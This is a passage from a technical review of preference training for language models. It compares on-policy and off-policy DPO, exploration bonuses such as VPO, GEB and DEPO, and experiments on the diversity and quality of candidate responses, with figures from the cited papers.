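On-policy sampling offers no advantage at low precision, because both approaches need the first batch. Until the policy changes, every response comes from the starting model, and learning much from it takes roughly C pairs. After that, using a fixed dataset multiplies the number of pairs required by 1/ε², while on-policy DPO multiplies it only by a logarithm. Under a slightly stronger assumption about how C(r) grows, the best plan uses large first and last batches and smaller ones in between.

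The theorem assumes that the features stay fixed, that some choice of weights gives exactly the target policy, and that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model. A language model's features change during training, so the table shows how the two resource requirements grow but isn't useful for planning a budget.

The paper also proposes a sampler that removes the dependence on C. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution called an optimal design. The developer computes this design before training to minimize the largest uncertainty about any response. If responses differed only in length, the design would draw half its samples from the shortest and half from the longest. Two rounds of about dR²/ε² pairs are then enough, where d is the number of features. But to compute the design, the developer has to go through the possible responses to every prompt.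 The developer must also be able to produce the responses it selects, including ones the starting model would almost never write.

The experiments test ordinary on-policy DPO, without this design. On a summarisation task, a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained for five on-policy rounds, with a larger reward model as the judge. A comparison model trained for five epochs on the pairs from the first round. Over five runs, the on-policy model kept improving, while the comparison model stopped improving early and got worse after its first epoch. On general chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 score of 32.0%. Off-policy DPO raised the score to 41.3% after three epochs, while three rounds of on-policy DPO raised it to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%.

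These results fit the theory, but on the summarisation task the on-policy model was also trained on five times as many different judged pairs. Part of its advantage may come from the extra data, and the experiments did not measure coverage itself.

REBEL, which measures its penalty from the previous policy, showed the compounding problem in the same chat test. Its score peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, while a corrected version was still improving at 44.1%.

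### Why resampling can miss a rare good response

When the best response is rare, the first batch of samples limits progress. If β is 0.1 and one response has a reward 1 point above all the others, the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective raises its probability relative to theirs by a factor of e^(1/β), or about 22,000. The target policy could therefore write this response half the time even though the starting model writes it once in 22,000 samples. A developer who draws two candidates per round would probably need thousands of rounds on that prompt to see the response once, and until then no comparison can directly favour it.

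Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, nevertheless prove that plain sampling works in the long run. In each round of their algorithm, the current policy writes one response and the reference model writes the other. The algorithm then updates its estimate of the judge's preferences and switches to the best policy under that estimate. They measure performance by regret, which is the policy's total shortfall from the best possible objective value over T rounds. Regret grows only with the logarithm of T, whereas the earlier bound for general preferences grew with the square root of T and required deliberate exploration.

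The proof relies on the KL penalty. When rewards or preference probabilities lie between 0 and 1, no candidate for the best policy can give a response more than e^(1/β) times its probability under the reference model, so the reference model has some chance of generating any response the best policy might give. But the regret bound includes the same factor, which is 7.4 when β is 0.5, 22,000 when β is 0.1 and 485 million when β is 0.05. Kim and colleagues put the usual range in practice at 0.01 to 0.1, where the guarantee may need far more samples than any developer can collect.

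### Adding an exploration bonus

An exploration bonus is a term in the training objective that favours responses on which there is little data. Three earlier methods use one: exploratory preference optimization (XPO), self-exploring language models (SELM) and value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO). All three follow the principle of optimism, which means acting as if uncertain options were as good as they could be, given the data.

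Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, set out how VPO does this. In each round it chooses the reward function r that maximises

$$\ell(r) + \alpha\Big[\max_{\pi} J(\pi, r) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\, r(x,y)\Big]$$

Here ℓ(r) measures how well r fits the judged pairs, J is the KL-penalised objective, π_cal is a fixed "calibration" policy, and α sets the strength of the bonus. Among reward functions that fit about equally well, VPO picks one under which the best policy would beat the calibration policy by a wide margin. Substituting the exact solution for π turns the term in brackets into

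$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}} \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The bonus rewards the policy for making the calibration policy's responses less likely. XPO and SELM in effect use the reference model as the calibration policy, so they lower the probability of responses that the reference model already tends to write.

In the earlier example with three responses, the DPO loss was the same for the policies (2/3, 1/3, 0) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.7). If the reference model writes y₁ and y₂ equally often, the average of −log π over its responses is 0.75 for the first policy and 1.96 for the second. The bonus therefore favours the second policy, which writes the unseen response y₃ 70% of the time. That would be a serious fault with a fixed dataset, since y₃ could be terrible, but iterative training tests y₃ in the next round, when the judge compares it with the other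 responses. Until then, the policy may produce bad responses, and the bonus contains no information about whether y₃ is worth trying.

### A bonus that cancels out

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that one theoretical version of the bonus, which uses max J(π, r) without subtracting the calibration policy's average reward, has no effect. The fit to judged pairs depends only on the gaps between rewards, so adding 1 to every reward raises the bonus by 1 without changing the fit or the resulting policy. The bonus therefore gives no reason to prefer one policy over another. If the penalty uses certain other divergences instead of KL, the same bonus pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

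VPO's calibration term removes this loophole, because adding 1 to every reward also adds 1 to the calibration policy's average reward. Li and colleagues accept that XPO, SELM and VPO encourage exploration as implemented, so their proof is a criticism of the theory behind the bonus more than of the methods in practice.

Their replacement, the general exploratory bonus (GEB), has the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[u f'(u) - f(u)\big]$$

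The function f defines the divergence, κ sets the strength of the bonus, and u can be any function that stays above a minimum value and falls as the policy's probability for y rises. For the KL divergence, the expression in brackets reduces to u, apart from a constant. The paper tests three choices for u, based on −π, 1/π and arctanh(1 − π). All three reward the policy for making the reference model's responses less likely, with the strongest effect on the most common ones. In practice, the method applies the bonus only to rejected responses, so that the chosen ones do not lose probability.

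The main trial trained two models for three rounds, with a reward model as the judge. It then drew 64 responses to each held-out prompt and measured how often they beat the model's original responses:

| Method, with a KL penalty | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

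SELM and XPO each beat iterative DPO on one model and lost to it on the other. GEB's gains over DPO were between 1.2 and 2.6 points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO scored 25.7% and the three versions of GEB scored 28.3%, 26.1% and 24.9%. GEB's advantage is small and depends on the version.

### Which responses to compare

A bonus can make the policy write unfamiliar responses and still lead to uninformative comparisons. Li and Yan construct a case with three possible responses, where the best has a reward of 1 and the other two have a reward of 0. The starting policy writes all three equally often, and the calibration policy mostly writes the best one. VPO draws both candidates from the current policy, and with probability 4/9 neither of the first two is the best response. The data then contain no comparison between the best response and the other two, and optimism relative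 to the calibration policy assigns the other two the highest possible reward and the best response the lowest. If the highest reward divided by β is 10, the policy now writes the best response less than once in 22,000 samples. It keeps comparing the other two with each other, which doesn't reduce the uncertainty that led VPO to favor them. With a probability of at least 16%, this continues for about 11,000 rounds.

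XPO and SELM avoid this case by drawing one response from the current policy and one from the reference model. But if the reference model nearly always writes something bad, the policy's response almost always wins, and the judge rarely compares two good responses. Li and Yan prove that this can also waste a very large number of rounds, although their example guarantees only a loss of at least 0.01 per round, with probability at least 1 in 64.

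They propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, and using the current policy for calibration when choosing the next reward function. The opponent then improves along with the policy. Their regret bound grows with

$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

and depends only polynomially on the other quantities, while the earlier bounds grow with √T but contain a factor exponential in the maximum reward divided by β. The slower rate costs little when β is small. Over a million rounds with β at 0.1, √T is 1,000 and the new expression is about 1,400, compared with an exponential factor of 22,000 if the maximum reward is 1.

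However, the analysis treats responses as separate options with no features in common, and the bound includes the square of the number of possible responses, which is astronomically large for a language model. The paper identifies a real flaw in how the earlier methods choose comparisons, but it has no experiments to show how often the flaw matters in practice.

### Estimating uncertainty from past comparisons

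Another approach is to measure directly what the existing comparisons leave uncertain. Xiong and colleagues represent each pair by ψ, the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, and combine all past pairs in a matrix V. The uncertainty about a new pair is

$$\sqrt{\psi^{\top} V^{-1} \psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_{s} \psi_s \psi_s^{\top}$$

where λ is a small positive constant and I is the identity matrix. Suppose there are two features, λ is 1, and the judge has compared 99 pairs that differ by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second. The uncertainty is 0.1 for another pair of this kind and 1 for a pair that differs by one unit in the second feature. In their algorithm, a main policy writes one response according to the best current estimate of the reward. A second policy writes the other and looks for the greatest uncertainty relative to the main policy,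 within a KL limit. If the starting data already have good coverage, the reference model can take the second role.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the same measure as a bonus. Their method, DEPO, takes its features from the hidden states of a frozen model and chooses the policy that maximises

$$\sum_s \log\sigma\big(\beta[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big) + \alpha \sum_s \sigma\big(\beta h(y'_s) + b_s\big), \qquad b_s = c\,\sqrt{\psi_s^{\top}V^{-1}\psi_s}$$

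The first sum is the DPO objective, where h is the same log-ratio as before. Here y′ is one of the two responses in each stored pair, and c is a scaling factor. The second sum rewards keeping y′ likely, adjusted for how unusual the comparison was.

The adjustment does not always strengthen the incentive. The slope of the logistic function σ is steepest at zero, so if βh is 0, raising b from 0 to 2 cuts the incentive for y′ by more than half. If βh is −3, the same increase makes the incentive more than four times as strong. The bonus therefore mainly helps uncertain responses that training has already made much less likely. Because it applies only to stored responses, it can keep the policy from dropping one too early but cannot steer the policy towards responses it has never generated.

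DEPO's regret bound grows with √T and exponentially with the size of the reward weights. With d features, its exploration term is generally proportional to d√T. If past comparisons cover every direction in feature space to at least a degree γ, that term becomes √(dT/γ) plus a term that does not grow with T. Zhang and colleagues present this as an improvement, but they assume that the feature vector ψ has length at most 1, so γ cannot exceed 1/d and √(dT/γ) is never smaller than d√T.

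The case for DEPO therefore rests on its experiments. After three rounds with Llama-3-8B-SFT, it scored 41.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 36.1% for DPO, 38.2% for XPO and 40.1% for POPO, a similar method whose bonus ignores past uncertainty. On held-out prompts, DEPO's win rate was 74.1% and DPO's was 72.5%. This gain needed careful tuning, since DEPO's win rate fell to 72.2% when the bonus was ten times weaker and to 72.4% when it was twice as strong. A test of different samplers partly supports Li and Yan's argument about weak opponents. DEPO's average reward was 0.21 when the current policy wrote both responses and −2.63 when the previous policy's responses were paired with the reference model's.

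Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, leave the policy's objective without an exploration bonus and select the comparisons instead. For each prompt, a model with 9 billion parameters writes 16 responses. A reward model with 100 small prediction networks estimates the outcome of every possible pairing, and the judge sees the pair on which these predictions vary most:

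$$(y, y') = \arg\max_{y,\,y'}\; \mathrm{Var}_{z}\big[\,p_z(y \text{ beats } y')\,\big]$$

where p_z is the prediction of network z. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." The method thus increases candidate diversity where it could change the judge's answer.

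With fewer than 20,000 judgments, this method matched a model trained on 200,000 judgments of the starting model's responses. That is by far the largest gain in this group of studies, although part of it comes from updating the policy after every 64 prompts. The thousandfold saving at a million judgments is an extrapolation. The method needs fewer judgments but not less computation, since it generates 16 responses for every two it uses. A good response that appears once in 22,000 samples would still be missing from nearly every set of 16.

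### New behaviours or higher scores

Almost all of these gains are measured as win rates, which cannot show whether exploration found anything new. The win rate rises if training raises the frequency of a good answer from 5% to 60%, but it would also rise if the model had never written that answer before training. A judge that sees one pair at a time cannot distinguish these cases.

Asghari and colleagues used a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro both to simulate the human choices used in training and to score the results. Zhang and colleagues likewise used the training judge for their held-out win rates. Under this setup, a policy that had found a weakness in the judge would look the same as one that had found better answers. DEPO's lead over DPO was larger on AlpacaEval 2.0, which is a better check because it uses a different judge.

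Direct measurements of diversity are mixed. Li and colleagues report that GEB's responses were less probable under the reference model than those of iterative DPO. But responses can also be less probable because they are longer or oddly worded, and the share of distinct four-word sequences was nearly the same, at 84.2% with DPO and 84.2% to 84.5% with GEB. DEPO's comparisons were spread more evenly across the feature space, with a score of 0.81 out of 1, compared with 0.73 for DPO. This shows that the judge compared more varied pairs, but not that the policy learned new behaviour from them.

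Tests with checkable answers rule out the possibility that the policy has only learned to score well with a judge. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on preferences derived from running its programs. The original model solved 3.8% of medium-difficulty problems, compared with 14.5% after DPO and 18.8% after DEPO. On hard problems, the model solved 8.7% after DPO and 9.7% after DEPO. These figures count only one attempt per problem, so they could rise because the model more often wrote correct programs it could already write.

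Li and colleagues ran the most relevant test, on mathematics. They removed every training problem that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts, which left 12,000 whose correct answers were harder to sample. A program checked the answers. On three benchmarks, the average share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was 56.9% after DPO and between 61.9% and 62.8% with GEB. Repeating one common answer helps less when a model has 16 attempts, so this is better evidence that exploration widened what the model could do. But every training pair needed a correct response, so some policy must already have been able to write one. The comparison also leaves out the starting model's score, so the gap could instead mean that DPO lost some correct solutions that the bonus preserved.

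## Experiments on who writes the candidate responses

Iterative training changes several things at once, because the judge evaluates newer, more numerous and often more varied responses. A simpler experiment keeps the prompts, judge and training method the same and changes only the model that writes the candidates. Researchers have mostly used this design to compare on-policy with off-policy data, and the result depends heavily on which model they train.

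### The 2024 case for on-policy data

Two studies from 2024 helped establish the view that a model learns best from its own responses. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues had an 11-billion-parameter model label the pairs in four public datasets. In the offline runs, a 770-million-parameter policy trained directly on the labelled pairs. In the online runs, the researchers used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then judged new responses from the policy. The online runs therefore had no extra information about preferences, but they reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

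Coverage is one possible explanation, since a changing policy writes a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset contains. To test it, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them. The shuffled pairs have the same coverage as the online run, but overall they improved offline training very little, except on a dataset of chatbot comparisons, where they closed most of the gap with online training. Light shuffling did no harm, so it may be enough to train the policy on a pair at roughly the time when it would write such responses itself.

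When the policy learned only to imitate the winning response in each pair, without contrasting it with the losing one, shuffled data worked about as well as online training. Whether coverage can explain the gap therefore depends on the loss.

High-quality responses did not close the gap either. Tang and colleagues used the final online policy, which had a high win rate, to generate both responses in every pair, but offline training on these pairs produced a policy only slightly better than the starting model. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better than pairs from two later policies, so Tang and colleagues recommend candidate responses close to what the model already writes.

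*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) examines when fresh responses matter. In one artificial task, the best response was the shortest possible, which the starting model rarely wrote, and PPO did better the more often it drew new samples. In another, the best response was of average length, which the starting model wrote all the time, and drawing new samples more often made almost no difference. This fits the theory in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, where fresh samples help by moving the candidates towards the target policy. However, these experiments varied the age of the responses but not which model wrote them.

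Some developers now use only on-policy candidates. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, for example, samples four per prompt. For safety data, it keeps a pair only if the best response scores above 3 and at least 1 point higher than the worst, which excludes prompts whose four responses are equally good or equally bad.

### Two rounds in four orders

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with two successive rounds of DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already had preference training, while Zephyr-7B and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 had only had supervised fine-tuning. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from models ranging from GPT-4 to much weaker open ones.

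For off-policy data, Sun and colleagues used two of the four UltraFeedback responses to each prompt. For on-policy data, the model in training wrote two new responses at temperature 0.7. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, chose the winner in every pair. The researchers then tested all four orders of the two kinds of data and measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's own.

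| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

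In the first round, training on its own (on-policy) responses raised Llama-3's win rate by 9.45 points, while training on other models' (off-policy) responses raised it by 3.14. Zephyr gained more from off-policy responses, 12.65 points compared with 5.58. After that off-policy round, Zephyr's own responses became the better source and raised its win rate by another 12.51 points. Training on-policy first and off-policy second left Zephyr's win rate 11 points lower. Zephyr wrote better responses after a round of off-policy training, so the on-policy responses differed between the two orders.

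Phi-2 lost 1.60 points in the first round when it trained on its own responses and gained 0.16 when it trained on off-policy ones. With 805 prompts and win rates near 5%, the standard error is roughly 0.8 points, so these differences are weak evidence by themselves. But off-policy data did better from all three of Phi-2's starting points, and with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. Those two models also had very low win rates, and Pythia got worse in the first round with either kind of data.

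### The two-stage account

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing preference training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, a model has learned little about the judge's preferences, rarely writes a response the judge would rate highly, and benefits most from diverse candidates. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it can already write good responses and benefits most from high-quality candidates. On this account, Llama-3 was in the second stage from the start, Zephyr entered it after a round of training on off-policy data, and Phi-2 never left the first.

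To test this explanation, the researchers built a third dataset for Zephyr, in which Llama-3 wrote both responses to every prompt. These responses are off-policy for Zephyr but, like Zephyr's own, come from a single model. The table gives the gain in length-adjusted win rate, in points.

| Who wrote the pairs | Gain from the starting model | Gain after one off-policy round |
|---|---|---|
| Many models (UltraFeedback) | 12.65 | 3.00 |
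| Llama-3 | 5.41 | 8.55 |
| Zephyr | 5.58 | 12.51 |

The first column is the study's best evidence that diversity helps. Llama-3's responses helped Zephyr no more than Zephyr's own did, so using off-policy responses was not enough. Higher quality was not enough either. After adjusting for length, GPT-4 preferred a random response from the Llama-3 pairs to the chosen UltraFeedback response 58.8% of the time, yet the UltraFeedback pairs produced more than twice the gain.

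It is less clear that diversity made the difference, because of how Sun and colleagues measure it. Their score for a dataset of N pairs is

$$\mathrm{Div} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log \pi(y_w^i \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l^i \mid x)\big]$$

where y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. This is a gap in probability, not a difference in content. If a model gives each token an average log-probability of −1, a 200-token answer gets −200 and a 300-token version of the same answer gets −300, which makes a gap of 100. Two opposite answers of equal length could have a gap of 0. Gaps of 100 and −100 also cancel in the average. The researchers rely on how widely the score fluctuated during training, and it fluctuated more for the UltraFeedback pairs than for the Llama-3 pairs. Responses from many models probably do differ more in content, but differences in length could produce the same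 result.

Some of the drop from 12.65 points to 3.00 in the second column may be due to repetition, because Zephyr had just trained on UltraFeedback pairs and the second off-policy round seems to have reused them. When Zephyr trained on its own responses first, the UltraFeedback pairs still added 8.52 points in the second round.

Response quality also doesn't explain why Zephyr scored higher in that column when trained on its own responses than when trained on Llama-3's. Llama-3 probably wrote the better candidates, since its win rate was 24.6% and Zephyr's was 20.8% by then. The difference could be an advantage of on-policy data, but it appears only after the length adjustment. Without the adjustment, both versions of Zephyr finish at about 37%.

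### Finding the boundary between the stages

Sun and colleagues also propose a way to tell which stage a model is in. For each of 2,000 prompts, they take two responses from the model and two from the off-policy dataset, and PairRM judges the four possible comparisons between the two sources. If the off-policy responses win more often, the model is in the first stage and should train on them. Otherwise, it should train on its own responses. The test takes about 3.2% of the computation of one pass through the full dataset.

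The reasoning starts from an ideal distribution π_G, which gives a response more probability the more the judge likes it:

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_G(y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

The better source of candidates is the one whose probabilities rank responses more like π_G does. Nobody can compute the probabilities behind the off-policy dataset, so Sun and colleagues assume that each source assigns higher probability to its own responses than to the other's. For the trained models, this assumption held in 84% to 97% of comparisons. A source's agreement with the judge is then the share of comparisons its responses win.

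The paper defines its boundary score as the share won by the off-policy responses, but the reported values make sense only if it is the share won by the model's own responses. The boundary is 0.5. At the start, Llama-3 scored 0.62, Zephyr 0.40 and Phi-2 0.23. Zephyr's score rose to 0.66 after a round of off-policy training. The score identified the better source of responses in 14 of 15 cases, which covered five models tested from three starting points each.

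The one failure was Zephyr after a round of on-policy training. Its score of 0.58 meant that it should have continued training on its own responses, but it gained 5.46 points from them and 8.52 from the UltraFeedback pairs. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of length-adjusted comparisons judged by GPT-4. PairRM and GPT-4 therefore ranked the two sources differently, and the training result matched the ranking from GPT-4, which is also the judge for AlpacaEval.

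With SLiC-HF, an alternative to the DPO loss, the score was right in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, it favored on-policy data for Llama-3 after an off-policy round, but the win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7%.

These predictions are useful, but they give little support to the account's claims about diversity, because the score measures only whose responses the judge prefers. A developer who had never heard of the two stages could make the same choices by training on whichever source the judge prefers. That rule does seem to fail when Zephyr starts with Llama-3's responses, so most of the evidence for diversity comes from this comparison. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's stage depends on the off-policy dataset, so the same model can be in one stage with respect to one dataset and in the other with respect to another.

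### Pairing a model's own responses with others'

A developer can also mix the two sources. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested such mixtures in *AIR*, using an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that had been fine-tuned but not yet trained on preferences. For each prompt, they collected four responses from this model and four from a pool of other open models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored every response from 0 to 9. Each version of the dataset had four pairs per prompt, and the total number of pairs and the distribution of score gaps were the same across versions.

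Pairing one on-policy response with each of the four off-policy ones gave the best results. Averaged over six benchmarks, this beat pure off-policy pairs by 1.38 points and pure on-policy pairs by 2.56. Using responses from several models may help, since the pairs written by one model did worst. But variety doesn't fully explain the ranking, because pairs written entirely by other models did worse than the mixture. He and colleagues suggest that a mixed pair keeps training relevant to what the policy currently writes while providing a different response for comparison.

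A follow-up experiment found a much larger effect when it kept the half-and-half mixture but always took the chosen response from one source and the rejected response from the other. Training on the ordinary mixture gave an average score of 29.4 across three benchmarks. The average fell to 23.4 when the chosen response always came from the model itself, and to 15.9 when the rejected response always did, below the 16.9 the model scored before any preference training.

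He et al. think the model learned a shortcut. If one side of every pair comes from the same model, the policy can reduce the loss by recognising that model's style, without learning what makes a response better. When the model's own responses are always rejected, DPO also lowers the probability of nearly everything it would normally write. Selecting high-scoring chosen responses and low-scoring rejected ones may have contributed by widening the score gaps. Still, the drops of 6 and 13.5 points are far larger than the gain from mixing, so using several generators can do harm if the source of a response predicts whether it is chosen.

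*AIR* controls for more than most studies of this kind, but the mixture still changes several properties of the data. The other models' responses averaged about 430 tokens, weighting each model equally, while the trained model's averaged 318. The judge also wrote some of the candidates and gave its own responses the highest average score of any model in the pool. A repeat with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge again favoured the mixture, so the judge's preference for its own responses is unlikely to explain the result. The benchmarks cover chat, mathematics, coding and reasoning, so they do not measure how mixing affects safety.

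### What else changes with the generator

Sun and colleagues kept the prompts and the judge fixed, but the two kinds of pairs also differed in how they were selected. In the version of UltraFeedback they used, GPT-4 had already picked the pairs by the same best-against-random rule as in *Tulu 3*. Each on-policy pair was two unselected samples. PairRM relabelled both datasets, but the off-policy pairs still usually contained one response that GPT-4 had preferred to three others. If Zephyr had written four responses to each prompt and GPT-4 had picked the best, the first-round gap of 7 points might have been smaller.

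Off-policy training also increased the average length of Zephyr's answers from 824 characters to 1,903, while training on its own responses increased it to 1,278. For Llama-3, off-policy training shortened the average answer from 1,924 characters to 1,605, and the unadjusted win rate fell from 24.5% to 22.9%. Llama-3's 3.14-point gain from off-policy data therefore appears only after adjusting for length. The adjustment is reasonable because GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers, but it does not remove other differences in style, such as the use of lists.

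A more recent experiment found an advantage for on-policy data but has the same difficulty. In *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026), EuroLLM-9B wrote 64 responses to each prompt in seven languages. A reward model scored them, and the researchers formed pairs by the rule from *Finding the Sweet Spot*. Training EuroLLM-9B on one language's pairs changed its benchmark score in that language by −1.3 to +3.6 points. When the smaller aya-3B wrote the candidates instead, the changes were at most +1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative.

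Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains require on-policy data. But aya-3B was also the weaker model in all seven languages, with a Danish score of 48.4 against EuroLLM's 65.0. They sampled aya-3B at a temperature of 0.1 and EuroLLM at 0.7, so the off-policy candidate sets were probably much less diverse too. Any of these differences could explain the poor off-policy result. The advantage of on-policy data was also small, since most of EuroLLM's gains were around 1 point or less.

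An experiment on diversity would need to draw both versions of the dataset from the same generators, selecting similar responses for one and varied responses for the other. It would also need to match the two versions on score, length and the gap between chosen and rejected responses, and measure variety by the responses' content. Tang and colleagues' shuffled data come closest to holding the responses fixed, but they vary the order of training, not diversity. The comparisons between generators can help a developer choose a source of candidates for a particular model, but they cannot show how much of the benefit comes from variety.

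## Experiments on the quality and contrast of the paired responses

Several experiments vary the quality of the candidate responses and the gap between the two responses in each pair. These properties often explain more of the outcome than response diversity does.

### The policy that minimises the DPO loss

Pan and colleagues, whose theorem on unseen responses came up earlier, also work out which policy DPO is heading for. Let π_w be the distribution of chosen responses and π_l the distribution of rejected ones, and assume that the two responses in a pair are independent. If a pair consists of responses a and b, the odds that a is the chosen one are

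$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)}$$

DPO predicts odds of exp(β[h(a) − h(b)]), where h is again the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. The loss is lowest when the predicted odds match the true ones for every pair, so βh(y) must equal log(π_w(y)/π_l(y)) plus a constant. Rearranging gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

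This result requires the chosen and rejected responses to be independent, but it does not require the Bradley–Terry model. Independence fails when a judge picks the better response, because a response's chance of being chosen then depends on the response it is compared with. Independence is more plausible when one generator always writes the chosen response and another always writes the rejected one. The ratio is undefined for a response that neither distribution contains, which is another instance of the coverage problem.

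Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. Under the formula, this is exactly true if β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, because π_ref cancels and the best policy is π_w. In other cases the policy can be better than the chosen responses. Suppose every response is either good or bad, and that 80% of the reference model's responses are good, compared with 70% of the chosen ones and 60% of the rejected ones. The formula then gives a policy that writes good responses 86% of the time with β at 1 and 99.7% of the time with β at 0.1.

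### Better chosen responses or a wider gap

Pan and colleagues started from the same fine-tuned Tulu 3 model as He and colleagues. They collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and used a reward model to rank them from best to worst. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 scores after DPO on different pairings of these responses.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Score |
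|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 12.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Improving the chosen response raised the score by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one moved it by at most 2.9. Because a better chosen response also widens the quality gap within the pair, Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap about the same raised the score by 8.7 points for pairs with a large gap and 7.1 for pairs with a small one. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses the same raised it by only 1.4 and 0.8 points.

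Keeping the gap constant means improving the rejected responses too, so the first comparison shows the value of improving both responses in a pair. Separate tests by He and colleagues gave similar results. Training worked best with pairs in which both responses scored highly, and with pairs whose scores differed by a moderate 2 or 3 points on a scale from 0 to 9. Most of the effect in Pan and colleagues' table is specific to AlpacaEval, since accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark stayed between 78.6% and 80.8% across the same seven datasets.

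The quality of the chosen responses matters most when they are fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues prove that, for small β, DPO then approximates supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. This is because lowering the log-probability of a policy's own random samples has no effect on average, so only the effect of raising the probability of the chosen responses remains. In their test, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 35.8 for plain fine-tuning on the same responses.

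### Learning from two weak models

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if it could already write better ones. A toy task measured quality by the number of bold section headings. The chosen responses had more headings than the rejected ones but fewer than the starting model usually wrote. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses made the model write fewer headings, while DPO on the pairs made it write more than before.

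The same thing happened with ordinary instructions. The researchers kept only UltraFeedback pairs written by models weaker than Llama 3 and trained two Llama 3 models on them. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

| Model | Before | After imitating the chosen responses | After DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

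The gains from DPO are small, but imitation of the same responses did clear damage.

A larger experiment replaced the Tulu 3 preference data with pairs in which Qwen-2.5-3B wrote every chosen response and Qwen-2.5-1.5B every rejected one, with no judge. DPO on these pairs raised the fine-tuned Tulu 3 model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original data, which came from a large pool of generators with GPT-4o as the judge, raised it to 63.0. Pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models raised it to 59.3, although the better of the two scored only 45.8 itself.

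The chosen responses in these pairs had less varied wording than those in the Tulu 3 data. They contained 6.6 million distinct two-token sequences, compared with 11.0 million, despite being 60% longer on average. But the two responses within a pair were about equally dissimilar in both datasets (embedding similarity was 0.115 in the new pairs and 0.117 in the old). The experiment therefore shows that two generators can be enough for good benchmark scores, but it does not test what happens when candidate diversity falls.

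### Why two weak teachers can help

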